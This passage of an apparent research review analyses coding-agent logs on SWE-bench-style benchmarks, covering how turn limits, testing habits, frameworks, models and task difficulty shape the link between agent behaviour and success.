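RepairAgent most clearly shows how an iteration limit can affect the gap in turn count between failed and successful runs. It stops after 40 iterations, and Bouzenia and Pradel found that its failed runs averaged 40 iterations, while successful runs averaged 22. No run can exceed 40, so nearly all the failed runs must have reached the limit. If the limit had been 60 and none of those runs had found a fix in the extra iterations, the failed average would have risen to 60. The gap would have grown from 82% to 173%, even though the agent's first 40 iterations were the same.

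The largest gap in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 111.9%, may have a similar cause. It is for SWE-agent with a model they label "lm-32b", presumably SWE-agent-LM-32B. *SWE-smith* (2025) reports that most of this model's failed runs ended because they hit a cost or turn limit, and warns that its average turn count depends strongly on where the limits are set. The gap may therefore depend as much on the evaluation's settings as on the agent.

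A shared limit doesn't affect all models equally. *CodeClash* (2025) gave every model at most 30 turns per editing round, and only some models frequently used them all. The limit would strengthen the association between length and failure for those models and have little effect on it for the others. The time limit in *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of tasks built from scientific code, also affected models unequally. Qwen ran out of time in 37.3% of attempts, and its unsuccessful attempts averaged 48.5 minutes. Haiku never ran out of time, and its unsuccessful attempts averaged 7.7 minutes.

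A turn limit may change a run's length even if the run never reaches it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gave agents a limit of 120 commands and a counter showing how many they had used. Without the counter, agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *SWE-smith* uses a common shortcut to estimate how many tasks an agent would solve under lower limits. It takes runs with a limit of 75 steps and counts every success that took longer than the lower limit as a failure. That is reasonable if the agent doesn't know about the limit, but an agent that sees a counter might submit sooner under a lower limit.

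Limits probably don't explain the whole pattern. SWE-agent's failed runs in the first table averaged about 180 steps, far below the longest runs, but were still longer than its successful ones. However, a cost limit could have stopped some of them. The three large comparisons do not separate runs that hit a limit from runs that the agent ended itself. A simple check would be to compare only the runs that the agent ended. If the failed ones are still longer, limits cannot be the only cause.

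### Repeated attempts at one task

None of the three large comparisons can show whether length predicts failure when the agent and the task are both fixed, because each includes only one run of each agent on each task.

Suitable data should exist, since 28.0% of model-task combinations in *ScienceIDE* had both a success and a failure within the first three valid attempts. The closest existing evidence comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, who found that early behaviour separated such successes from failures no better than chance. However, they compared runs at the same number of tokens, so their result does not settle whether the longest attempts are the ones that fail.

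Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran Kimi K3 on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified and repeated each setup 15 times. The agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time, so there are hardly any failures to compare, but the runs show how much length varies when the task, its description and the model's effort setting are all fixed. The cost of a run typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of repeats would cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the usual amount. Cost and turn count were strongly correlated (0.95 on a logarithmic scale), so turn counts probably varied by a roughly similar amount.

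For ten of the 19 agents Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, failed runs were on average less than 34% longer than successful ones. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but ordinary variation could easily make a run that much longer than usual.

### What to do about a long run

The evidence supports flagging a run that is unusually long for its own configuration. The most likely reason for the length is often that the task is hard for that agent, so whoever responds to the flag should treat the task as hard rather than assume the agent has gone wrong.

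One such response is to hand the task to a stronger model. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated this with recorded runs on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, tries each task first. If it fails or runs out of time, the much larger GLM-4.7 starts over. This used 16.4% less computing time than giving every task to the large model, without solving fewer tasks.

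The researchers also simulated a system that was given each task's difficulty in advance and chose the model accordingly. It saved 17.9%, hardly more than the timeout did, which fits the view that running time mostly reflects difficulty. But the simulated system also switches models after a failure. If it detected failures with the benchmark's own tests, a developer without such tests would have only the timeout, and would probably lose some successes when the small model quickly submits a wrong patch.

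Restarting the same agent is harder to justify, because the task will be just as hard the second time. Srinivasan and colleagues found that letting a run continue nearly always solved more tasks, using fewer tokens, than restarting it.

Counting turns since something went wrong, instead of since the start, might give a more specific warning. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, and that successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed ones lasted much longer. They suggest that an agent should reconsider its diagnosis once a repair has taken far longer than successful repairs usually do. The advice is sensible, but the difference in length is partly because a successful recovery ends when the problem is fixed, whereas a failed one can continue until the agent gives up or hits a limit.

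These findings don't support preferring the agent with the shortest runs. Zhou and colleagues chose GLM-4.7-Flash for its low cost, and it finished in fewer turns than the Qwen models they tested. But one of those Qwen models had the highest resolve rate of the small models in the study.

### A limit of 40 actions

A fixed limit is the simplest way to use turn count, and probably the easiest to misuse. Badertdinov and Golubev report the average number of actions for several configurations on the same 110 tasks, so we can estimate how a limit of 40 would affect each one.

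They give only averages, but the share of runs above 40 also depends on how much run lengths vary. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of run length was between about a third and four fifths of the average. The estimates below assume a standard deviation of half the average and a log-normal distribution, in which a few runs are much longer than the rest.

| Configuration | Mean actions | Estimated share of runs over 40 |
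|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, framework similar to SWE-agent | 12.8 | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4, same framework | 24.4 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, low effort | 31.3 | 23% |
| Same, medium effort | 35.5 | 31% |
| Same, high effort | 39.8 | 40% |
| Same, highest effort | 54.4 | 66% |

The limit would be nearly useless for GPT-5.6 Sol, since a run could take three times as long as usual before reaching it. It would stop about two thirds of Claude Opus 4.8's runs at the highest effort, including many that would presumably have succeeded. The exact shares depend on the assumed spread, but the difference between the models remains large. The limit would stop 78% of those Claude Opus 4.8 runs if the standard deviation were a third of the average, and 53% if it were four fifths. In both cases, it would stop less than 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs.

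A limit would also distort any comparison between effort levels. Claude Opus 4.8 took 23 more actions at the highest effort than at the lowest, and more than half of the increase was exploration and reading. The number of actions after its last successful edit or passing test hardly changed, so the extra length does not appear to come from aimless work at the end of the run. A limit of 40 would cut off much more work at the highest effort than at the lowest, and could make extra effort look harmful.

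Developers also cannot correct for newer models by lowering the limit with each release. Newer GPT models took fewer actions, but in the same framework, the average for Claude Opus fell from 47.2 actions in version 4.6 to 33.2 in version 4.8, then rose to 47.6 in Claude Opus 5, so a limit tuned to version 4.8 would have been too strict for Opus 5.

The way a user writes a request can also change the turn count. Smékal kept the model and framework fixed and replaced a full task description with a short user story. Successful runs then took 16.4% more turns, with no measurable change in the solve rate. A team whose users write brief requests would therefore see more runs cross a fixed turn threshold, even if its agent succeeded just as often.

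A turn-count threshold is safer when it is based on recent runs of the same configuration on similar tasks, for example by flagging the longest tenth of runs, and recalculated whenever the model, effort setting or framework changes. This threshold would flag a tenth of runs even if every run succeeded, so it is better used to choose which runs to inspect or pass to a stronger model than to end runs automatically.

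## Test ordering

Turn count ignores what the agent does in each turn. Programmers have firm views about that, and some frameworks build them into their instructions. According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, SWE-agent's prompt tells the agent to read the relevant code, reproduce the error, edit the source and then rerun its script. Advice of this kind mixes up four measures:

- **Early testing:** whether the agent runs a test in the opening part of the run, usually before its first edit
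- **Test after edit:** whether it runs a test at any point after an edit (rule P7)
- **Test share:** the fraction of its actions that are tests
- **Explore first:** whether it searches or reads before its first edit (rule P1)

Three short invented runs show how easily they come apart.

| Actions in order | Early testing | Test after edit | Test share | Explore first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search, read, edit, test, submit | no | yes | 20% | yes |
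| test, read, edit, submit | yes | no | 25% | yes |
| edit, test, edit, test, submit | no | yes | 40% | no |

The run with the highest test share is the one in which the agent edited before reading anything.

### Testing in successful and failed runs

Testing after an edit hardly predicts success. In the data from Ma and colleagues, it was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33, and the average effect was +0.017. If half of an agent's runs test after an edit and half of all its runs succeed, that effect means a resolve rate 1.7 percentage points higher in the runs that test than in those that don't. By the method used earlier for the numerical measures, the effect is estimated to exceed +0.1 in about 14% of configurations and to fall below −0.1 in about 7%.

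A single test after any edit satisfies the rule, so long runs have more chances to satisfy it. Long runs also fail more often, which may hide a benefit of testing after an edit.

Test share avoids most of that problem, and its results favour testing more clearly. A higher share was associated with success in 55 configurations and with failure in 29. The average effect is still tiny. In a random pair of one resolved and one failed run, the resolved run has the higher share about 52% of the time.

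Counting tests instead of measuring their share suggests the opposite. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 runs by six models on mini-swe-agent. It looked only at test files that the agents wrote themselves. In runs with such files, agents executed them 6.45 times on average when they failed the task and 4.82 times when they solved it. An agent that can't find the fix keeps editing and testing, so more tests can mean more failed attempts at a repair.

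In the same study, agents wrote their first test file on average 41% of the way through successful runs and 37% of the way through failed ones. This is weak evidence against early testing, because failed runs are also longer. A test file written at turn 16 comes 40% of the way through a 40-turn run but 36% of the way through a 44-turn run. Writing a test file is also different from running an existing test, which an agent can do in its first turn.

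A yes/no measure of early testing may not vary enough to be useful, because the agent ran a test command early in most of the runs that Srinivasan and colleagues studied.

### Why explore-first is so hard to test

The explore-first rule has the least variation, which is the main reason only 40 of the 126 configurations have a usable effect. Exploring first was associated with success in 26 of these and with failure in 12. If positive and negative effects were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time, so the rule may have some predictive value. But the average effect is only +0.026, and a few exceptional runs may determine whether the effect is positive or negative in some configurations.

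In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 19 agents, SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus made its first edit at the very start of the run, whether the task needed a small patch or a large one. OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about step 9.5, also regardless of the task. The timing differs greatly between the two agents but varies little across tasks for either one, so logs from either agent alone cannot show whether exploring first helps it.

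### Comparing one agent with another

The alternative is to compare agents. Mehtiyev and Assunção took averages for each of the 19 and correlated them with the resolve rate:

| Average for each agent | Rank correlation with resolve rate |
|---|---|
| How late the first edit comes | +0.68 |
| Share of the first ten steps spent on patching | −0.78 |
| Share of all steps spent on validation | +0.50 |

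These numbers are much larger than any of the within-agent effects above, but they measure differences between agents. Better agents read for longer before editing and spend more of their steps on validation. A better model might do both and also write better patches for unrelated reasons.

The estimates are also imprecise. If the 19 agents were independent, a correlation of +0.50 would have a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.78, but several share a framework or a model. The Trae framework with the Doubao model is a striking exception, resolving 78% of tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation. SWE-agent with GPT-4 spent 13% of its steps on validation and resolved 23% of tasks.

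Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs that are likely to fail by checking for premature patching in the first ten steps. This doesn't follow from their results. If an agent starts every task in much the same way, the monitor will flag nearly all of its runs or almost none. It would then identify a weak agent, which the resolve rate already does.

The six models in the study by Chen and colleagues point the other way.

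| Model on mini-swe-agent | Tasks on which it wrote a test file | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

Each of the three stronger models wrote test files on fewer tasks than any of the three weaker ones. Six models are far too few to establish a negative relationship, and GPT-5.2 may well have run the project's own tests or checked its code with one-line commands. But ranking these six by how often they write tests, based on the pattern among the 19 agents that good agents validate more, would have put GPT-5.2 last.

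### Telling agents to write tests, or not to

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence than any of these correlations because it changes what the agent does. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new runnable test file. They told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts, and removed the standard prompt's line recommending edge-case tests. Each model attempted all 500 tasks, and the researchers compared the results with that model's published runs under the standard prompt.

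| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which its behaviour switched | Tasks resolved, before → after | 95% interval for the change, percentage points | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 → 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 → 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 | −49.0% |
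| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 → 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of tasks resolved is statistically significant. The result for GPT-5.2 is the most informative, because the model went from almost never writing test files to nearly always writing them and solved exactly the same number of tasks. Twenty-seven tasks went from failure to success and 27 from success to failure, which is probably mostly ordinary variation between runs.

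The DeepSeek result shows that a correlation in the logs can greatly overstate the effect of writing tests. Under the standard prompt, the model resolved 62.7% of the tasks on which it wrote a test file and 39.7% of the rest. If writing tests had caused this 23-point gap, preventing the model from writing them on about three quarters of the tasks should have lowered the resolution rate by about 17 points, or 85 tasks. The actual drop was nine tasks, and even the largest drop within the interval is only 5.8 points, so most of the gap must have another cause. Perhaps runs that had already gone wrong tended to end before the agent wrote a test.

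The experiment leaves open the possibility that test files help. Both models that had to stop writing them solved fewer tasks. Across the two, 113 tasks went from success to failure and 91 from failure to success. Chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about one time in seven. The results are compatible with a real loss of two or three percentage points, which some developers would accept to cut input tokens by a third or a half.

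The experiment also had only one run per task for each model and prompt, and for some models the framework version or provider changed between the two prompts. Agents could still run existing tests and inline checks, so the experiment covers only the writing of new test files. Neither prompt included an instruction to test before the first edit or after each edit, so the experiment did not manipulate test order.

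### Changing who writes the tests

*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment, which varied the quality of the tests. The work is split between two agents. A test agent reads the issue and the faulty code and writes a test without seeing any attempted fix. Separate software runs the test and accepts it only if it fails on the faulty code. A repair agent then writes a patch, which the software submits at once if it passes the test. If the patch fails, the repair agent sees the test output and can revise the patch up to five times, but it cannot change the test.

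One of their examples is a Django task in which a function should reject an argument of the wrong type. The repair agent's patch checked the type only when the argument was not empty, so the function still accepted an empty list. The patch failed a test that the test agent had written for an empty list, and the repair agent corrected the condition.

With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 81.5% to 85.7%. The result was very different for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model, which Tao and colleagues kept as the repair agent while changing only the source of the tests. They then repeated the comparison with a version of the model they had trained to make repairs. A test counts as valid here if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the human fix.

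| Source of the tests | Tasks with a valid test | Qwen repair agent, resolved | Trained repair agent, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's own tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

The same repair agent therefore does worse with feedback from Qwen's tests than with no feedback, and better with feedback from GPT-5.6 Sol's tests. The resolve rate rises with the share of valid tests for both versions of the repair agent. By linear interpolation between the two Qwen test writers, the tests stop doing harm when between 41% and 45% of tasks have a valid one. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points, but it suggests that tests can be wrong fairly often and still be worth running.

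A patch that passes the test goes straight to the benchmark, so the outcome is the same as it would be without the test. The resolve rate can fall only when the test rejects a correct patch and the repair agent then breaks it. For Qwen's own tests, these losses were larger than the gains from catching real mistakes.

A valid test is not always enough. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests raised its resolve rate only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while feedback from the benchmark's own tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues think limited coverage may be the reason. Each generated test targets one behaviour, but the median task on SWE-bench Pro has three FAIL_TO_PASS tests, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified.

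The runs that produced these gains also used more computation than the runs without tests, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the improvement could therefore come from having more attempts at the patch, though extra attempts cannot explain why Qwen's tests made results worse.

### Tests that reject good code and tests that accept anything

Together, the experiments suggest that testing helps when the tests are right. A bad test can reject a correct patch, as in the Qwen runs, or accept a wrong one, which is harder to notice because the run ends with a passing test.

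*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, asks agents to write tests for existing code, then replaces the code with a stub that does nothing and checks whether the tests fail. In one task, the stub for a function that processes email always returned 0. GPT-5.4 had written a test for a mailbox whose messages had all been read, where the correct result is also 0, so the test passed on both the working function and the stub.

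Many tests in agents' logs cannot fail in any useful way. In the runs that Chen and colleagues studied, the test files Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for tasks it solved contained about 20 statements that printed a value and five that checked one. The other four models with enough test files to analyse also printed more than they checked. Printing is a sensible way to find out what code does, but the agent must then judge the output itself, and it may do so with the same misunderstanding that produced the patch. This may partly explain why telling GPT-5.2 to write test files did not help, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained four points from tests that had to fail on the faulty code first. The models and procedures also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

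Skill at writing tests varies a lot between models. Using the same framework, models completed between 18.6% (MiniMax M2.5) and 43.3% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the test-writing tasks in *SWE Atlas*. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that better models wrote fewer tests and aimed them at more specific gaps. A high test count could therefore indicate a weaker model.

If test quality depends on the model, whether a testing measure predicts success or failure could depend on the model too. Agents would do better in the runs where they rely on their tests if those tests are good, and worse if they are bad. One result from the comparison by Ma and colleagues fits this explanation. For both test after edit and test share, model family explained more of the disagreement between configurations than random labels did, while framework did not. But they did not measure the quality of any agent's tests,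 so this is still a hypothesis about the 50 to 33 and 55 to 29 splits.

A developer can take old bugs with known fixes, ask the agent to write a test for each, and count how many tests fail before the fix and pass after it. This count is probably a better guide to whether to require the agent to test than its test share is.

### Whether the agents could see the benchmark's tests

Ma and colleagues give another reason to distrust the testing measures. They believe that the agents could see the benchmark's tests, and they warn that agents may have tested less because they already knew whether their patches passed. If so, a low test share might reflect only that knowledge.

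They are probably mistaken about the setting. Like OpenAI, Tao and colleagues describe the official tests as hidden from the agent. In their runs, feedback from those tests raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 81.5% to 89.7%. That gain would be hard to explain if the agent could already run the tests.

The leaderboard submissions, which are also the main source for Ma and colleagues, provide further evidence. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agents' attempts at the 12 short-fix tasks that nobody solved. The patches passed the agents' own tests but failed the benchmark's. An agent that could see the benchmark's tests would have had little reason to submit those patches. These attempts do not establish what happened in all 126 configurations, and it might not be clear from a submission's log that it broke the rules.

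The warning that agents may have skipped tests because they already knew the result does not apply if the tests were hidden. In that case, a passing test in these logs means only that the patch satisfied the project's existing tests or tests the agent wrote, and the strength of that evidence depends on who wrote the test.

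## Whether the framework, the model or the tasks explain the disagreement

If testing helps only when the model writes good tests, then the model determines what a high test share means. Ma and colleagues mostly favour the framework as the explanation for the disagreement between configurations, whereas Mehtiyev and Assunção call the model the primary driver of both outcome and behaviour. Configurations may also disagree because they solve different tasks.

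### How much the labels explain

Ma and colleagues tested the framework and the model with meta-regression. This method takes the effect size from each configuration and measures how much less the effects vary among configurations with the same label:

R² = 1 − τ²(after) / τ²(before),

where τ² is the variance of the true effects before and after the regression takes the labels into account.

The squared distances of the earlier effects (+0.50, +0.40, +0.20 and +0.10) from their mean add up to 0.10. If the first two configurations share one framework and the last two share another, the squared distances from each framework's own mean add up to only 0.01. Ignoring sampling noise, the framework then explains 90% of the variation.

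Framework explains 64.3% of the variation in turn-count effects across configurations, and model family explains 10.0%. These shares can overlap because they come from separate regressions. The researchers did not estimate framework and model family together because 119 configurations are too few to do so. If the turn-count effects have a standard deviation of 0.17, as estimated earlier, the standard deviation would be about 0.10 among configurations that share a framework and 0.16 among those that share a model family.

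### What random labels explain

These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the 119 configurations are spread over 43 framework labels. Apart from mini-swe-agent, the frameworks average about two configurations each. When a framework has only one configuration, its label accounts for that configuration's effect perfectly, whatever the actual cause.

Ma and colleagues measured this problem with a permutation test. They shuffled the framework labels among the configurations 2,000 times and recalculated R² each time. Across the 13 numerical measures, random labels explained 33% of the variation on average and 45% at the 95th percentile. Real labels count as evidence only if they explain more of the variation than nearly all of the shuffled ones.

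| Measure | Framework R² | Model-family R² | Label that beats chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn count | 64.3% | 10.0% | framework |
| Transition entropy | 51.4% | 17.5% | framework |
| Revisit rate | 50.8% | 20.3% | framework |
| Motif entropy | 48.0% | 16.7% | framework |
| Self-loop rate | 46.1% | 18.3% | framework |
| Cascade rate | 44.4% | 21.3% | framework |
| Backtrack rate | 43.8% | 20.7% | framework |
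| Repetition rate | 39.1% | 13.1% | neither |
| Post-error motif ratio | 39.1% | 27.3% | model family |
| Modification ratio | 36.3% | 14.3% | neither |
| Error rate | 35.5% | 25.9% | neither |
| Exploration ratio | 34.7% | 16.1% | neither |
| Test ratio | 34.2% | 32.1% | model family |

The turn-count result easily passes the test, because real framework labels remove about 47% of the variation that random labels would leave. For error rate they remove about 4%, so its 35.5% figure is almost entirely what random labels would produce.

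For each of the seven measures that pass, at least 84% of configurations with a measurable effect agree on the direction. None of the five numerical measures with a serious split in direction passes. The framework therefore helps explain how strongly a short run predicts success, but there is little evidence that it explains why a high error rate goes with success in one configuration and failure in another. The paper's title, *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, refers to this difference in direction.

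Low late entropy (P6) is the exception. Its direction splits 45 to 46, and framework explains 47.6% of the variation (p = 0.016). But P6 is one of seven yes/no rules, and if the seven tests were independent, at least one would give a p-value this low by chance about 11% of the time. P6 is also the rule most sensitive to its threshold.

For four signals, model family explains more than random labels would, but framework does not: test ratio, post-error activity, fast recovery (P4) and testing after an edit (P7). For testing after an edit, framework explains 38.1% and family 37.8%. Only family beats chance here because there are fewer family labels than framework labels, and random labels explain less when there are fewer of them. Ma and colleagues report that framework explains 2.1 to 6.4 times as much as family, but they compare raw percentages, which favours framework for the same reason.

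The framework and model family labels also overlap. Only 74 of 792 possible combinations of framework and model family appear in the data (9.3%), and 36 of 44 frameworks appear with a single family, so differences attributed to those frameworks may have been caused by the models. The family labels also group together models that perform very differently. SWE-agent resolved 15.1% of tasks with Claude 3 Opus and 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet, but both models have the same family label.

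### Holding the model or the framework fixed

Rombaut points out that comparing agents that use different models cannot show whether the framework or the model caused a difference in behaviour. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem in two smaller sets of runs. The first covers Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in eight frameworks each and GPT-4o in six.

The researchers measured the framework's influence with η², the share of the variation in a measure's ranks that the framework label explains. A value of 0.14 conventionally counts as large. Across 27 tests of action measures, η² ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, with medians of 0.78 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.33 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. They also compared pairs of frameworks on the same tasks with the same model. Between 84.5% and 95.5% of those comparisons showed significant differences, so task difficulty does not explain the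 result.

The second set runs 33 models from 15 families on one framework, mini-swe-agent. To compare the influence of framework and model family, the researchers grouped configurations by the shape of their runs and looked within each group. Framework explained more than model family in 44 of 63 comparisons, but among the configurations with the longest runs, family explained more in 12 of 18. The crude family labels probably understate the model's influence here too, although mini-swe-agent changed during the period, which could make that influence look larger than it is.

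Frameworks clearly change what agents do, but these comparisons don't test whether error rate is associated with success, which is the point in dispute. The same data could be used to test this. If a higher error rate is associated with success for some of the 33 models on mini-swe-agent and with failure for others, differences between frameworks cannot be the cause of that split. Ma and colleagues do not report whether this happens.

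### The case for the model

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that changing the model moved the resolve rate by up to 51.5 percentage points in SWE-agent and 31.5 in OpenHands, with six models tested in each. Changing the framework moved it by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

They also counted how often two agents had the same outcome on a task. Two agents agreed on 71% of tasks when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 85% to 88% when both used Claude 4 Sonnet, and 93% when both used Claude Opus 4.5. Agents with the same framework but different models agreed on 47% to 85% of tasks in SWE-agent and 66% to 88% in OpenHands.

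Much of this contrast follows from the resolve rates. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet cannot agree on more than 48.5% of tasks in SWE-agent, because one solves so many more than the other. The two most similar models in OpenHands agreed on 88% of tasks, as often as any two frameworks running Claude 4 Sonnet. The agreement figures confirm that the models differ greatly in strength, but they provide less independent evidence than they seem to.

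Mehtiyev and Assunção also argue that frameworks matter less as models improve, because the gap between frameworks fell from 19.4 to 3.8 to 0.9 points over three Claude generations. The first two figures compare SWE-agent with OpenHands, whereas the third compares Sonar with OpenHands. In their data, a third framework, EPAM-AI, resolved 76.8% of tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet. Including it raises the middle gap to 10.2 points. The gap still falls, but three values that do not all compare the same frameworks are weak evidence for a trend.

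The two studies largely address different questions. Ma and colleagues examine what changes the link between a behaviour and success, while Mehtiyev and Assunção mainly examine what determines success. A framework could change how run length relates to success without changing how many tasks the agent solves.

The two studies do conflict over behaviour. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the same model performed about as many validation actions per run in SWE-agent (18.2) as in OpenHands (20.0), though it wrote more reproduction scripts in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands. They conclude that the framework's prompt affects which tools the model uses but not how much work it does. However, they compared two frameworks with broadly similar loops, while Ma and colleagues cover more varied designs. Ma and colleagues also mostly compare shares of actions, which can change a lot even when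 the total number of actions does not.

### Experiments that cross models with frameworks

Unlike the leaderboard data, some recent experiments run every chosen model in every chosen framework, so neither label can stand in for the other. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, tested four models in four frameworks, with four attempts at each task. These are the average percentages of tasks solved on a set of 45 from SWE-bench:

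| Model | DeepAgents | OpenCode | Pi CLI | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 31.1 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 15.6 | 48.9 | 42.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15.0 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 26.7 |

DeepSeek beats MiniMax in Codex CLI, but MiniMax solves almost twice as many tasks as DeepSeek in OpenCode. Across these 16 scores, differences between the models' averages account for 34% of the variation, differences between the frameworks' averages for another 34%, and the particular pairing of model and framework for the remaining 32%. Because so much depends on the pairing, it isn't useful to rank the model and the framework by importance here.

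The pairing effects also depend on the benchmark, and can even reverse between benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a run ended normally with a result the benchmark could score, whether or not the result was correct. They compared each pairing's rate with the rate predicted from the averages for its model and framework. Kimi in Codex CLI was 17.6 points below this prediction on the SWE-bench tasks and 14.4 points above it on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts.

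Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found much smaller differences between frameworks. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks they could use from SWE-bench Verified. The median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched frameworks and when they reran the same configuration. Averaged over the models, no two frameworks differed reliably.

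Some pairings of framework and model still made a difference. With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger task set, where the model's responses were often cut off at the output limit, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than those of the other two frameworks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, its solve rate was 14 points higher than mini-swe-agent's. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in every run with every framework, which fits the idea that very strong models depend less on the framework.

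How well the model, framework and benchmark were connected may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Liu and Han cite a case in which one framework scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A large framework effect can therefore come from a simple fault, such as a patch that never reaches the scorer. Such a fault affects anyone using that setup, but the resulting score is weak evidence about the framework's workflow.

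### Habits that identify a configuration

Frameworks that solve similar numbers of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three frameworks on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between frameworks, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

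The kinds of failure also differed between frameworks, in similar ways for both models. OpenHands accepted a plausible but wrong solution in six failures with Qwen and eight with MiniMax, while the other two frameworks had no failures of this kind. Vats and Golev treat these patterns as properties of the framework. The evidence is weaker for failures at a limit, because OpenHands and Goose had a cap of 40 turns and OpenCode had only a time limit.

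Models have recognisable habits too. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised each configuration in a profile of eight averages, including how much it explored, how often it tested and how often it stopped without a passing test after its last edit. The profile excluded outcomes, token counts and tool names. They split their repositories into two halves, computed each configuration's profile separately on each half, and matched each profile from one half to the most similar profile in the other. This identified the right configuration out of 111 in 85.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

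Among the 107 configurations that shared one framework, the match was right in 85.5% of cases, so differences between frameworks cannot explain why the profiles were recognisable. The mix of tasks might have helped, because the researchers did not fully control which tasks each configuration had attempted. A second test reduced that problem by comparing each configuration with the others on the same task. It used 16 configurations and 111 tasks in five programming languages. Profiles from three of the languages identified the configuration in the other two in 90.3% of cases.

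*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports a similar result with a different method, identifying agents from their logs nearly 90% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. None of these results establish that a model's habits carry over to a new framework. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a method for checking which model a coding agent uses, and it builds a separate set of reference profiles for each framework.

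Agents have recognisable habits, so a measure can predict success in pooled logs just by indicating which agent produced the run. This is another reason to distrust results from pooled logs.

### How tasks alone could reverse a sign

Tasks account for far more of the variation in success than models or frameworks do. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), across 642 tasks, the task explains 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeds, the model 2.7% and the framework 0.3%. If about half of runs succeed, the last two shares still correspond to standard deviations in success rate of about 8 percentage points between models and 3 between frameworks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which covers several benchmarks, also attributes about a third of the variance to task difficulty.

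This affects whether a measure is associated with success or failure, because each configuration fails on a different set of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks, and the medium tasks are all crash bugs, so reproducing them fills the log with errors. Suppose also that two agents behave identically on every task and differ only in which bugs they can fix.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | r for error rate |
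|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, both agents | 10% | 30% | 10% | |
| Weak agent | resolved | failed | failed | +0.5 |
| Strong agent | resolved | resolved | failed | −0.5 |

The weak and strong agents have the same error rate on every task, yet success correlates with lower error rates for the weak agent and higher error rates for the strong one. Someone who saw only these correlations could mistake them for evidence that the weak agent fails after errors while the strong one persists through them.

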